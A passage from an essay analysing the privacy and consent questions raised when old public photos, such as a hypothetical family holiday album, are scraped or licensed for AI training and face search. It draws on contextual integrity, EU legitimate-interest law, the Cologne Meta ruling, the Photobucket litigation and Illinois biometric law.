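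A rule based on consent would be easier to apply, but it would require only Ana's permission, not Ben's or his child's. A rule based on whether the page was public would be easier still, but it would allow everything in the table that began with a crawler. Contextual integrity gives fairly definite answers about face search and OkCupid's transfer, but an uncertain one about training. Much of that uncertainty comes from disagreement about how much good image generators do, which a simpler rule would obscure.

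The lack of precedent is also easy to exaggerate. In 2009 there was no norm about training software, but there were norms about strangers who collected other families' holiday photos for their own business, and most people would have found such a stranger odd at the very least. A developer can argue that its purpose is better, but under contextual integrity that argument belongs in the evaluation of the practice and doesn't remove the initial presumption against it.

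### Whether training passes on information about Ana

Developers can object that training moves no information about anyone, since a model learns what beaches and faces generally look like and gives its users those patterns and nothing about Ana. If they are right, contextual integrity does not apply, because it deals with flows of personal information.

The objection is largely correct about what users receive, except for the rare photos that a model memorises. Nissenbaum also concedes that her theory has trouble with data that has no meaning to people. Her example is a mark in wet sand, which may turn out to be a footprint, then the footprint of a man with a limp, and finally that of an escaped prisoner. Norms can apply only once someone knows what the mark is. The electrical pulse from a mouse click is like the mark in the sand. The same could be said of a single weight in an image generator,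 which is why no norm about holiday photos applies to it.

But the objection does not apply to the earlier flow that occurred when the developer downloaded the photo and its caption. How serious that flow is depends on what the developer does next. A company that keeps the files for years, lets its staff browse them and shares them with contractors has given Ana's pictures many new recipients. A company that deletes each picture within seconds of using it has done much less, and the complaint against it is more about how it used the photo than about the flow, which is another reason to add a sixth parameter.

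General patterns can also reveal things about people who were never in the training data. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which worked out from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant. She argues that norms about shopping do not automatically cover this new information, and that the retailer has to justify having it. Software trained on dating photos to guess whether a man is gay creates a similar flow of information about every man whose picture someone gives it. That flow can violate contextual integrity, but the person wronged is the man in the picture. The daters whose photos trained the software have a separate complaint about how the researchers or developers obtained and used their pictures.

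### Why preferences are not norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu think it is a mistake to determine the norm for old photos only by asking people. They examined nine studies that used contextual integrity to test the privacy of language models. All nine treated laws, policies or people's stated preferences as if they were privacy norms, and none carried out Nissenbaum's evaluation.

They argue that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but can still violate the stranger's privacy. By the same reasoning, California's exemption for public information doesn't show that a scraper who relies on it has respected anyone's norms, because the law may have fallen short of those norms.

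Another difference is that a preference is what one person would like, whereas a norm is a rule that people hold each other to, even if some of them dislike its purpose. American doctors must report certain diseases, and patients might prefer that they did not, but the reports protect everyone's health. Majorities can also be wrong about what is fair to a minority, or may have put up with a practice because they saw no way to stop it.

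*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study outside the nine, shows how norms and preferences get mixed up. In it, 300 American ChatGPT users each rated 30 invented cases in which someone shared their conversations. Ratings improved when the case mentioned consent, anonymity or the removal of identifying details. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference. If these ratings were norms, the recipient would hardly matter for chatbot data, which is difficult to reconcile with the theory the study relies on. If they are preferences, the result may mean only that people distrust every recipient, an explanation Tran and colleagues suggest.

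Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point, but propose that groups of experts, such as academics, government representatives and people from industry, deliberate to establish norms. That has its own risk, because the groups would include AI developers but not Ben. Surveys at least reach people like him. A sensible analyst would use them to find out what posters and depicted people believe and object to, then ask whether those objections protect something that matters, such as being able to appear in a friend's holiday photo without becoming searchable.

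## What people who post can reasonably expect

A developer that trained on Ana's album could argue that she should have expected it, because most people have now heard that AI companies collect pictures from the web, and that anyone who leaves photos on a public page therefore has little reason to complain about the copying. Whether this argument works depends on what "expect" means and on which year's expectations count.

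### Predicting a use and having a right to object

To expect something can mean to predict it or to be entitled to it. A cyclist who leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a station may predict that someone will take it, but he is still entitled to find it where he left it.

A person can also fail to predict something without having any right to prevent it. Patients may be surprised that doctors report infectious diseases, but they never had a legal right to secrecy on that point. So even though Ana did not foresee image generators in 2009, it does not follow that training on her photos wronged her. Likewise, someone who knows about AI training when they post photos in 2026 does not lose the right to object to it because of that knowledge.

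When American courts decide whether a police search was lawful, they ask whether the person actually expected privacy and whether society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Justice Harlan proposed this test for constitutional protection in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where FBI agents had recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth.

Prediction still matters morally because people who foresee a use can guard against it. If Ana had known in 2009 what would happen to public photos, she could have restricted the album or left out the pictures of the child. But only Ana had that chance, and her foresight alone would not have protected Ben or his child.

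### Which year's expectations count

Suppose Ana posted the album in 2009, a crawler copied the page in 2014, a developer trained a model on the photos in 2023, and someone used the model in 2026. In 2009 she could foresee that search engines might list her page and that a stranger might save a picture. By 2014 she might have heard of face recognition. She could not have foreseen an image generator until the last few years.

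As with norms, the best reason to choose 2009 is that she made her decision then. A developer could reply that she kept making it, since she could have taken the album down at any time. If she left it up after the news about scraping had spread, she seems to have accepted the risk.

That reply is somewhat persuasive if a developer first copies the photo in 2026, but it doesn't apply to a developer that already has a copy from 2014. It also assumes that Ana remembers the album and can still log in. Dominique Allman Papa, whose children's pictures ended up in MegaFace, had largely forgotten her Flickr account.

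European data protection law refers to what people can reasonably expect when their data is collected. When a user uploads a photo to a platform that later trains on it, posting and collection happen at the same time. A scraper collects the photo later, without Ana making any decision or knowing about the copying. If her expectations were judged as of that later date, developers would gain by waiting, just as they would if today's norms applied. It seems fairer to judge her expectations as of the date of posting, and to count later knowledge against her only if she really had it and could still have kept the photo from the developer.

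The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, accepts that expectations matter but warns that the argument from people's past expectations can go too far. He was defending Meta's plan to train on its users' public posts, which gave them a well-publicised chance to object beforehand. If even that were insufficient, he argues, nobody could train AI models in the EU. This is a good argument for a company that can write to all its users, but a scraper usually cannot contact Ana, and neither Meta nor a scraper can easily contact Ben.

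The date problem is smaller for people who post now, but it remains. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, wants developers to consider whether people could expect both the methods and the consequences of a use, according to Hogan Lovells' *Processing personal data while developing an AI system*. Someone who posts a portrait in December 2026 can expect that a company may train a model on it, but may not know that the site's next owner will sell the archive or what buyers will do with it in 2040.

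### What surveys have measured

Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Few knew that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their views also varied with who did the research, what it was about and how the researchers published it.

The survey's answers about awareness show what users predicted, while those about consent come closer to showing what they felt entitled to. The survey was exploratory, and people who answer questions about research may not be typical. But Twitter users mostly wrote for strangers, and if many of them did not foresee that academics would read their posts, people who shared family albums with friends probably did not foresee much more. The survey also predates current image generators, so it is useful evidence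 of what people foresaw at the time, which researchers cannot learn by asking them to remember now.

Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Katie Shilton used a more controlled method in *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data* (2021). They showed American Facebook users short invented cases and varied the details to separate the effect of each. Respondents rated how acceptable and worrying each case was. Their ratings depended on the researcher's field, the type of content, the purpose, and whether the users in the case knew about the data collection.

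In *Privacy Interests in Public Records* (2017), Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum applied the same method to facts that American authorities already publish, such as marital status, criminal records and property ownership. Respondents' judgements depended on who received the information and who supplied it, as well as on its type, which suggests that people see a privacy interest even in public information. The researchers asked respondents whether each case was appropriate, which is a better guide to what people are entitled to than asking whether they would like it.

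The evidence on AI training is less rigorous. In 2025 noyb, which was campaigning against Meta's plan to train AI on users' data, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their data this way, but the other 93 per cent did not necessarily all object, since some probably didn't care. People can also dislike a use they fully expect, so the figure is weak evidence of what users expect.

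Studies of tweets, Facebook posts and property records are an imperfect guide to how people feel about holiday photos, which show other people and often reveal where they were. *The New York Times* traced people in MegaFace and found that some were indifferent and others worried, but a few interviews cannot establish how common either reaction is. Together, the studies suggest that many people did not foresee strangers reusing their posts in bulk, and that they distinguish between uses of information that is already public. The studies do not establish how much weight a court should give those views.

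### Expectations in the legitimate-interest test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use personal data without consent on the ground of legitimate interest. In an opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), set out three conditions that a developer must meet:

1. The developer or someone else has a lawful interest that is clearly stated and real. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
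2. The developer needs the personal data to pursue that interest. If a model trained without personal data would do the job, the developer fails here.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the developer's interest.

People's expectations matter under the third condition, which lawyers call the balancing test. Under the GDPR's preamble, the test depends partly on whether people can reasonably expect the use "at the time and in the context of the collection". A surprising use can tip the balance against the developer, but does not automatically do so.

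The EDPB says national regulators should examine, among other things, whether the data was public, whether the person had any relationship with the developer, what kind of site the data came from, what privacy settings it offered, and whether people know that their data is online. The last factor could matter a great deal for Ben's child, who has never heard of the album. Ana's choice of the "public" setting would count against her, but less against him, since he didn't make it.

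The EDPB says that a company may describe AI training in its privacy policy and still fail to show that users could reasonably expect it. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could change people's expectations by editing a document that few of them read. The test looks at the "average" person, according to Morgan Lewis' *GDPR* (2024), a law firm's summary of the EDPB's draft guidelines on legitimate interest, so Ana would not have to prove what she personally thought in 2009.

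People's reasonable expectations are one factor in the balance, and a developer's safeguards are another. If the balance goes against a developer, the developer can try to change the result by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires. The EDPB's examples include waiting between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object, and offering an unconditional opt-out. For scraping, it suggests leaving out particularly intrusive sites and content that could expose people to abuse.

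The CNIL published its recommendations on legitimate interest and scraping on 19 June 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *CNIL publishes recommendations on legitimate interest*. It accepts that developers will usually rely on legitimate interest because they can hardly obtain consent from everyone. To judge what people reasonably expect, a scraper may consider whether the data was public, what type of website it came from, and whether the site restricted scraping through its terms or robots.txt file, as Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* explains. Clifford Chance's *Web scraping for AI development* (2025) adds that the CNIL wants scrapers to honour such restrictions, avoid sites likely to hold data about minors, and exclude health forums and genealogical databases.

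These rules would have kept some of the worst material out of the big image collections. But a site's restrictions don't reliably show what its users expected, because only the owner sets them. A robots.txt file that allowed crawling in 2016 isn't evidence that Ana expected anyone to train software on her friends' faces.

### The Cologne ruling on old posts

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had to apply the test to old photos in May 2025, when the consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW sought an urgent order to stop Meta's planned training on its European users' public posts. Meta already held the posts, so the case involved no scraping. The court refused the order on 23 May, four days before training was due to begin.

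The judges could establish an expectation of AI training only for material posted from 26 June 2024. Meta had announced on 10 June that it would begin training on 26 June. It postponed the plan after regulators objected, but the court thought its basic intention was clear by then. The Hamburg data protection commissioner, who took part in the hearing, put the date at 27 May 2025 and confirmed that his view also covered pictures.

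For earlier posts, the judges noted that much of the public had long known nothing about AI or its need for training data. They accepted that people might have had to expect scraping after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but Meta had not developed that argument. Social networks often protect their users from scrapers, and Meta's terms do so. Users therefore had good reason to think the material in their accounts was safe from scraping. The judges also thought that building a new AI model went far beyond the general product improvements that users might expect.

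Meta won all the same.

| Material | Could people expect AI training? | Could they prevent it? | Why the court allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own posts from 26 June 2024 | Yes | Yes, by objecting or making the posts non-public | Users had to reckon with it |
| A user's own earlier posts | Not established | Yes, in the same ways | Users had an effective way to refuse |
| Data about other people in a user's posts | The court did not rely on this | Only if the account holder acted | The court thought the impact on them was small |

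If Ana had posted her album on Facebook, her case would fall in the middle row. The court's finding about 2009 would favour her, but she would still have to object to stop the training. Ben would be in the bottom row, where neither his expectations nor an objection could help him. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court reasoned that the interference was fairly slight, especially given Meta's safeguards, and that specific harm to any third party was unlikely.

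That assessment of the impact is plausible for training, because Meta had taken steps to remove identifying details and models seldom memorise a picture that appears only once in the training data. But the assessment is Ben's only protection, and it depends on the court being right about the technology. The judges acknowledged that children's photos would enter the training set through adults' accounts, and that nobody could object on behalf of schools and nurseries with public pages.

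The court also gave Meta's interest great weight because the EU wants to lead the world in AI. It took this aim from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which refers to secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. The preamble doesn't settle whether training on old family photos serves that aim, which the judges had to decide, among other things. The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in another Meta case in 2023. It doubted that improving a product could override users' interests when the processing was on a large scale, had a significant impact and was not something they could reasonably expect.

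The judges agreed that a user who posts sensitive information about a friend, such as details of their health, cannot waive the friend's protection. But they thought the ban on using such data would apply only once the friend asked for its removal. They were not certain, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, and would have considered asking the Court of Justice in full proceedings. Under this rule, Ben's child would have to request the removal of a photo he doesn't know about.

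The ruling is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but the judges examined the evidence only briefly, as German courts do in urgent cases. A scraper also cannot simply rely on the ruling. The court said that scraping would intrude much more on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not work there. A scraper that copied the same album from a public page could not email Ana or offer her a form.

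### Changes to the law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new article that would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate AI.

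The text is not law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it and the Council must then negotiate with the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

Cornelißen points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the article would mainly end a dispute about whether they may. noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the article "digital expropriation" and sees a massive loophole in it. The effect depends on how much of the balancing test survives. Because the article refers to the existing ground, developers would appear to still have to weigh people's interests, including what they could expect. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states also want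 to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. Recognisable photos would then still count as personal data.

A new article would nevertheless change expectations. Once the law expressly mentioned AI training, developers could argue that everyone who posts in Europe has fair warning. That argument would be reasonable for photos posted after the change, but not for older ones, such as an album from 2009.

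### Whether scrapers can create their own permission

Diamantis feared that companies could turn a practice into a norm by persisting in it, and they could change people's expectations the same way. If the law protects only what people expect, scrapers can keep copying photos until people are resigned to it, then treat that resignation as permission. *The Great Scrape* observes that scraping that people once thought dubious is becoming commonplace.

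The US Supreme Court considered an extreme version of this problem in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). If the government announced on national television that officers would from now on enter homes without warrants, the court said, people might stop expecting privacy at home. Their actual expectations could not decide such a case, and judges would have to ask what protection people ought to have.

In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested how quickly privacy expectations change, using national surveys from before and after a 2014 Supreme Court ruling that police generally need a warrant to search a phone. Just after the ruling, people who had heard of it expected slightly more privacy in their phones, but a year later the effect had gone. This suggests that expectations are more stable than the circularity objection assumes. The study weakens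 the objection but doesn't refute it, because one court ruling that increased privacy differs from a decade of scraping, which people notice through repeated news stories and their own experience.

European authorities have tried to keep companies from justifying scraping by pointing to how common it is. Meta gave the Cologne court press releases from large AI companies to show that scraping for training was normal. The judges replied that an industry's habits, which might be abusive, do not shape what people can legitimately expect. The EDPB's draft guidelines take the same position, and the German consumer federation vzbv (2024) agreed in its comments on them that common practice in a sector is not enough to establish such an expectation.

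The Cologne ruling still allows a weaker form of this circularity. The judges refused to count what other companies did, but they counted what Meta had announced. By that reasoning, a company can lower its users' expectations by issuing a press release. The announcement was also an odd thing to rely on, because Meta postponed the plan soon afterwards. A user who posted a photo in August 2024 could fairly have believed that regulators had stopped it. The better justification for the result, whatever users expected in 2024, is that Meta later wrote to them and let them refuse.

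The CNIL says in *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) that scraping has fundamentally changed the use of the internet, since third parties may now collect anything a person publishes there. The CNIL treats this as a risk that developers must reduce, but a scraper's lawyer could quote the same sentence to argue that everyone who posts has been warned and should expect scraping.

"Reasonable expectation" is best treated as a question about entitlement. What Ana could fairly count on does not depend on how many companies have already ignored it. A practice would affect her entitlement only if people knew about it and had a real chance to refuse it. Search engines come fairly close to meeting this condition, because most people know about and benefit from them, and a site's owner can keep a page out. Scraping for AI before 2023 does not meet it. Meta's announced training may meet it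 for users who received the notice, but not for the other people in their pictures.

The drawback of this solution is that someone must decide what people are entitled to expect. The surveys can inform that decision but are not enough to settle it, since respondents may be resigned or may not have thought about the benefits of a use they dislike. Judges and regulators can disagree, as the Cologne court and the Hamburg commissioner did when their answers about a single company's announcement differed by eleven months. They may also be influenced by their own views about how much a country needs AI. Legislators have a better claim to settle the question for everyone, but AI companies can lobby them much more easily than people like Ben can.

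If reasonable expectations meant whatever people predict will happen to their photos, a survey could settle some of these arguments. But posters could then reasonably expect less each time a company ignored their wishes and the news spread, because more people would predict the same treatment. A judge who decides what Ana was entitled to expect has to give reasons, which she can challenge on appeal.

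## Whether posters and the people in their photos consented

A developer that cannot show that people expected a use may still argue that they agreed to it. Consent would be the stronger defence, because people can permit uses that nobody would have predicted. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has written of the "moral magic" of consent, which turns a trespass into a dinner party. European developers can avoid the question of consent by relying on legitimate interest. Elsewhere, companies often defend new uses of old photos by pointing to something the poster accepted or failed to refuse.

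### What valid consent requires

When someone consents, they release another person from a duty owed to them. Ana can therefore permit things that would otherwise wrong her, but she cannot do this on Ben's behalf. The GDPR defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and requires companies to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. For a photo, this means the person knows who will use it and how, can refuse without penalty, agrees to a specific purpose, and can later change her mind.

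The power to withdraw is the most debatable of these requirements. Someone who sells a house cannot take it back, and a professional model may sign a release she can't revoke, but both know roughly what they are giving up. Someone who agrees to AI training on a family album does not know what the software will do in ten years or where she will be living, so she needs the power to withdraw more than they do.

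Contract law requires much less. Someone who ticks a box marked "I agree" is usually bound by pages of terms they have not read. Many disputes about old photos arise because a company has a contract, or says it has one, and treats that contract as consent to everything in it.

### The licence in the terms of service

When Ana opened her account, she would have accepted terms that gave the photo-sharing site a broad licence to her pictures. A site needs some licence, because copying, resizing or displaying a photo without permission can infringe copyright. But companies write these licences far more broadly than hosting requires. Consumer Reports' *Photoshop of Horrors* quotes an older Adobe licence that let the software company reproduce and modify users' content to operate or improve its services. Adobe has since reworded the licence to rule out training generative AI on that content.

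Almost any training could count as improving a service. The photo app VSCO faced complaints about similar wording in May 2026, and its chief executive, Eric Wittman, defended it in PetaPixel's *VSCO Terms of Use Explained* (2026). He said the legal language had to be broad but did not let VSCO own or sell anyone's photos. He also said that VSCO may use public posts by non-paying members to develop AI features, and that most creative platforms do the same. He was more open about this than many companies are, but a member who had read only the licence could hardly have inferred that policy.

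Few people read a site's terms before agreeing to them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Almost all agreed to its terms, and 98 per cent missed clauses that let the network share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

The American contract scholar Karl Llewellyn argued in 1960 that a person who signs a standard form agrees to the general type of deal and gives blanket assent to the unread clauses, unless these are unreasonable. This is a sensible answer to the objection companies can raise that modern commerce would stop if a contract covered only the clauses people had read. On Llewellyn's view, Ana's acceptance covers backups, thumbnails and moving her files to a new server, because they belong to the deal she made. It does not cover training a commercial image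 generator on her friends' faces, which was not part of any photo-hosting deal in 2009.

Ana granted the licence to the site, so a developer that scraped her page without a deal with the site can't rely on it.

### Photobucket's emails to dormant users

A company whose old terms don't cover a new use can try to change them. Photobucket did so in 2024, when it wanted to license users' pictures to AI developers. No scraping was involved, since the company already held the files. It had about 13 billion photos, but most of the people who had uploaded them were gone. Many left in 2017, when the company imposed high hosting fees, according to *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, on Eric Goldman's blog. (Goldman is a law professor who has followed internet contracts for many years.)

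On 15 July 2024 Photobucket emailed its users *Important Updates to Terms of Use, Privacy* (2024). From 22 July, anyone who kept using the service, "such as having us store your uploaded content", would be consenting to the new terms. These let Photobucket license or sell public uploads to other companies, which could scan them and measure people's physical features to train AI. The licence also covered "the subsequent uses derived therefrom".

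Users had 45 days, from 22 July to 5 September, to opt out before any sale took effect. If they opted out, Photobucket would delete their account and all their photos, so they had to download anything they wanted to keep. People who missed the deadline could still opt out, but only from later sales. The email offered no way to keep an album on Photobucket without licensing its public pictures. According to Goldman's blog, users who followed the link to delete their accounts had to go through the new terms first.

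Some of these emails probably went to addresses nobody checked any more. One copy is still on a Google Groups mailing list, where the counter showed one view.

In December 2024, the Chicago artist Mac Pierce and three other people sued Photobucket, seeking to represent millions of users, as well as people who appeared in the photos but never had an account. Courthouse News' *Photobucket users and subjects sue to stop images from being sold* reports that they asked the court to block the company's licensing plan and award up to $5,000 for each intentional violation. According to the complaint, Photobucket had told Pierce by email that his photos might already have been sold for AI training.

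Photobucket (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case in December 2025. It had filed sworn statements that it had not licensed any images for biometric analysis or for generating AI images and did not intend to, so it argued that the plaintiffs were suing over something that might never happen. Photobucket discussed prices with several developers in 2024, but it may have dropped the plan once the lawsuit began.

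On 10 March 2026, Judge Philip Brimmer of the federal court in Colorado held that the plaintiffs could ask for a court order to prevent harm but had no standing to claim damages. He then had to decide who was bound by Photobucket's 2024 terms, because the company had added a clause requiring users to take disputes to a private arbitrator.

| Plaintiff | Connection with Photobucket | Must arbitrate? |
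|---|---|---|
| Mac Pierce | Agreed to the 2008 terms and last logged in in 2014 | No |
| Valerie Cumming | Agreed to the 2013 terms and did not use the site after that year | No |
| Niki Hughes | Agreed to the 2006 terms and last logged in by 2011 | Yes, except for claims about copyright information |
| Sean Hughes | Had no account but appears in photos that Niki Hughes uploaded | No |

Under Pierce's terms, "continued use" would mean accepting any changes. Brimmer held that leaving photos on the site without logging in for nearly ten years did not count as continued use. He reached the same conclusion about Cumming.

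Niki Hughes lost on this point because the 2006 terms had advised her to check the website periodically for changes. Brimmer held that she should therefore have kept up with the terms, and that she accepted the 2024 version by not opting out within 45 days. Goldman points out on his blog that Pierce's terms also told him to review them regularly. The outcomes may differ because California law governed her contract and Colorado law governed his, or because she admitted receiving emails about the changes. Goldman finds neither explanation persuasive, and it is hard to disagree, since few people check the terms of a website 13 years after they stop using it.

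A Shutterfly customer had lost the same way before Hughes. In a 2020 *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, Judge Mary Rowland of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sent the customer's claim over face scanning to arbitration under a clause that Shutterfly had added after the customer joined.

Judge Brimmer left most of the claims in the Photobucket case for the court to decide, but he stayed all of them until the arbitration ends. He also closed the case administratively, and either side can ask him to reopen it for good cause, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In complex decision, Judge Brimmer administratively closes lawsuit v. Photobucket* (2026) explains. This conflicts with Konieczny's (2026) report in *Photobucket Can't Escape AI Training Suit* that the case could "largely move forward", and with the title of the law firm Olshan's client alert, *Colorado Federal Court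 Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*.

Brimmer did not rule on whether anyone had validly consented to the sale of their photos. But his reasoning about Hughes could apply to that question, since the same update contained both the AI licence and the arbitration clause. If the update bound her, Photobucket could argue that she also granted the licence. Consent, however, requires more than a contract does. A company should need stronger evidence that a former customer agreed before it sells measurements of her face than before it tells her where she must bring a dispute.

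The philosopher A. John Simmons explained when silence can count as consent. His example is a chairman who announces a new meeting time and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they all knew he was asking, had a clear and easy way to object before a known deadline, and would not have suffered badly for doing so. Photobucket's email set a deadline and explained how to object. But many former users probably never saw it, and those who did could object only by giving up their albums.

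Photobucket emailed users about its AI plan and promised not to sell anything for 45 days, whereas a scraper gives neither notice nor a waiting period. Photobucket also had no duty to store old pictures for free forever. These points would justify charging former users or deleting their accounts after a warning, but not treating people who did not reply as if they had agreed. Photobucket could have licensed only the albums of users who said yes, but it would then have had far fewer than 13 billion photos to sell.

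Photobucket has since reversed its position and renamed its service Groupsy. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 11 August, say the company will never use customers' photos or videos to train AI. It also dropped its broad licence over public content for new uploads. Pictures that users made public before 6 February 2024 "may remain subject" to the terms that applied when they were uploaded. Those terms would usually predate the AI licence, but Photobucket can amend its terms again.

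### Muse Image and opting out

In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account in the Meta AI app and put that person's likeness into a new picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reports that Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, and they had to opt out if they objected. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out, and the talent agency CAA called for "clear, documented consent". Meta replied that it had built in protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people. It withdrew the tagging feature after three days.

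Meta's purpose in this case was fairly definite, and Instagram users could refuse without losing their accounts. Photobucket gave its former users less in both respects. But Instagram users who hadn't seen the news had no reason to look for the setting that let them refuse. Meta's safeguards against abusive pictures do not replace consent, because a person may object even to a harmless picture that a stranger makes of her at a party she never attended.

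People who don't opt out may simply be keeping the default, though companies sometimes argue that they must be content. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed, but when they had to opt out, 82 per cent remained donors. The question was the same, so much of the difference came from people keeping the default. A low opt-out rate for Muse Image would therefore have been weak evidence of what Instagram users wanted.

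Including people unless they opt out can still be justified when a use carries little risk, brings wide benefits and would be impractical if everyone had to be asked first. Search engines arguably qualify. But the justification is then the benefits, and the company shouldn't describe people who did nothing as having consented. Muse Image also had a practical alternative. OpenAI's Sora app, released in 2025, had users record themselves before their likeness could appear in other people's videos, and let them choose who could use their likeness.

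Even a perfect opt-out would have given only account holders a choice. If Ana's public account included pictures of Ben, he could not have changed the account's settings.

### When a scraper never asks

A developer that copies Ana's page from the open web does not email her or offer her a setting. At most, it can argue that she gave implied permission by publishing the page without blocking crawlers. An American court accepted a similar argument in *Field v. Google* (2006). Blake Field, a lawyer, had put his writing online and then sued Google for showing stored copies of the pages. He knew Google would store them and that he could prevent it by adding a "no-archive" tag. The court held that he had given Google a licence by leaving the tag out.

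That reasoning is fair to Field, who wrote and controlled his own website and understood how Google worked. He was like a person at Simmons's meeting who heard the question and kept quiet. Ana's position is different because the owner of the site that hosted her album controlled its robots.txt file, and in 2009 she had no idea that anyone would train software on the album. When Common Crawl copied a page in 2014, nobody was asking her a question that her silence could have answered.

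A scraper's lawyer would do better to argue that the scraping is justified without consent than to claim that people consented. Regulators and judges could then look at the risks and benefits openly.

### People in other people's photos

Ben did not accept any terms, and his child was five. Companies commonly make the uploader responsible for getting consent from people like them. Photobucket's *Biometric Information Privacy Policy* (2026) requires users whose pictures show other people to obtain "any necessary permissions or consents". Photobucket also offers paying customers a tool that sorts their photos by face on their own device, but takes no responsibility for their use of the tool on other people.

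A clause like this may decide who pays if Ben sues, but it cannot create consent that Ben never gave. If Ana ticked a box stating that everyone in her pictures had agreed, her statement would be false. Photobucket would also have good reason to doubt such statements, since few people get signed consent for beach photos.

Sean Hughes's case shows the legal position of people like Ben. Brimmer held that because Sean had never agreed to Photobucket's terms, the arbitration clause did not apply to him and he could still go to court. But only account holders could opt out, so he couldn't. If Niki Hughes had wanted to keep her album, he would have had to persuade her to delete it.

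Parents can normally consent for a young child, but Ana is not the child's parent. Even if Ben had agreed, it isn't clear how far his agreement should reach. Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that parents should not close off choices the child could make as an adult. Parents have to decide about school and medical treatment while the child is small, but the decision about whether a company may keep his faceprint for decades can wait until he is 18.

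This leaves parents free to share family pictures, and even to let a photographer use one in an advertisement, provided the use is limited. It is also a reason to let the child cancel the permission later. Ben's child is now about 22 and could decide for himself if someone told him he had the choice.

### The Illinois written release

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, comes closer than most American laws to requiring real consent. Before a company obtains someone's faceprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the faceprint, for what specific purpose and for how long. The person must then sign a release, on paper or electronically. A parent can sign for a child. Even with consent, the company may not sell the faceprint or otherwise profit from it.

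These rules protect any "person", including people who have never been customers. Ana could not sign for Ben, and her contract with the photo site could not replace his signature. A release for unspecified future uses would also be invalid, because the company has to state a specific purpose.

Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, tested how far this protection goes. His friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook computed a "face signature" from each face in order to suggest whom to tag. Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Holds Face Signatures Used for Photo Tag Suggestions* reports that a federal appeals court ruled against him in June 2024. The trial judge had thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from strangers. The appeals judges rejected that reasoning, because the act does not distinguish between users and non-users. Zellmer lost because Facebook could not identify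 him from the signature. It compared each signature with stored templates of its users, and he had no template. The law firm Benesch summarised the rule in a client alert by Kogan, Eisen and colleagues, quoting the court's statement that face scans "are not covered by BIPA if they cannot identify a person". (BIPA is the act's usual abbreviation.)

The outcome is reasonable if Facebook discarded signatures that matched nobody. It would not help a face search company, which keeps Ben's faceprint with links to his other photos so customers can identify him. Such a company would need his release if the act applied to its conduct.

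A company that sells old photos has a better defence. Photobucket argued that the act expressly excludes photographs, and that storing or licensing them is not collecting faceprints. The act does exclude photographs, but courts have often held that it covers faceprints computed from them. A buyer that ran face recognition on the archive would therefore have to get Ben's signature. To hold the buyer to that, Ben would first have to find out who it was.

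Two other cases show how hard it is for people in photos to use the act. Tyrone Brantley sued Prisma Labs, whose Lensa app turns selfies into AI drawings, alleging that it took his biometric data from LAION-5B. He had not put his pictures in the dataset himself. In August 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit because Brantley lacked standing and the court lacked jurisdiction over the company, according to Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear* (2024). Graduates had somewhat more success suing Candid Color Systems, which markets graduation photos. Bloomberg Law's *Candid Color Systems Narrows Privacy Suit Over Graduation Photos* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed their claim that the company had profited from their biometric data but let a narrower suit continue.

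The act gives little protection against an ordinary image generator. A developer can train one on Ben's picture without computing a faceprint, and in that case doesn't need a release from him.

### Consent to uses not yet invented

Ana could not have named image generators in a 2009 consent form because they did not exist. If consent must always be specific, nobody can agree in advance to a new technology, and an archive would have to contact everyone again before using its photos in a new way.

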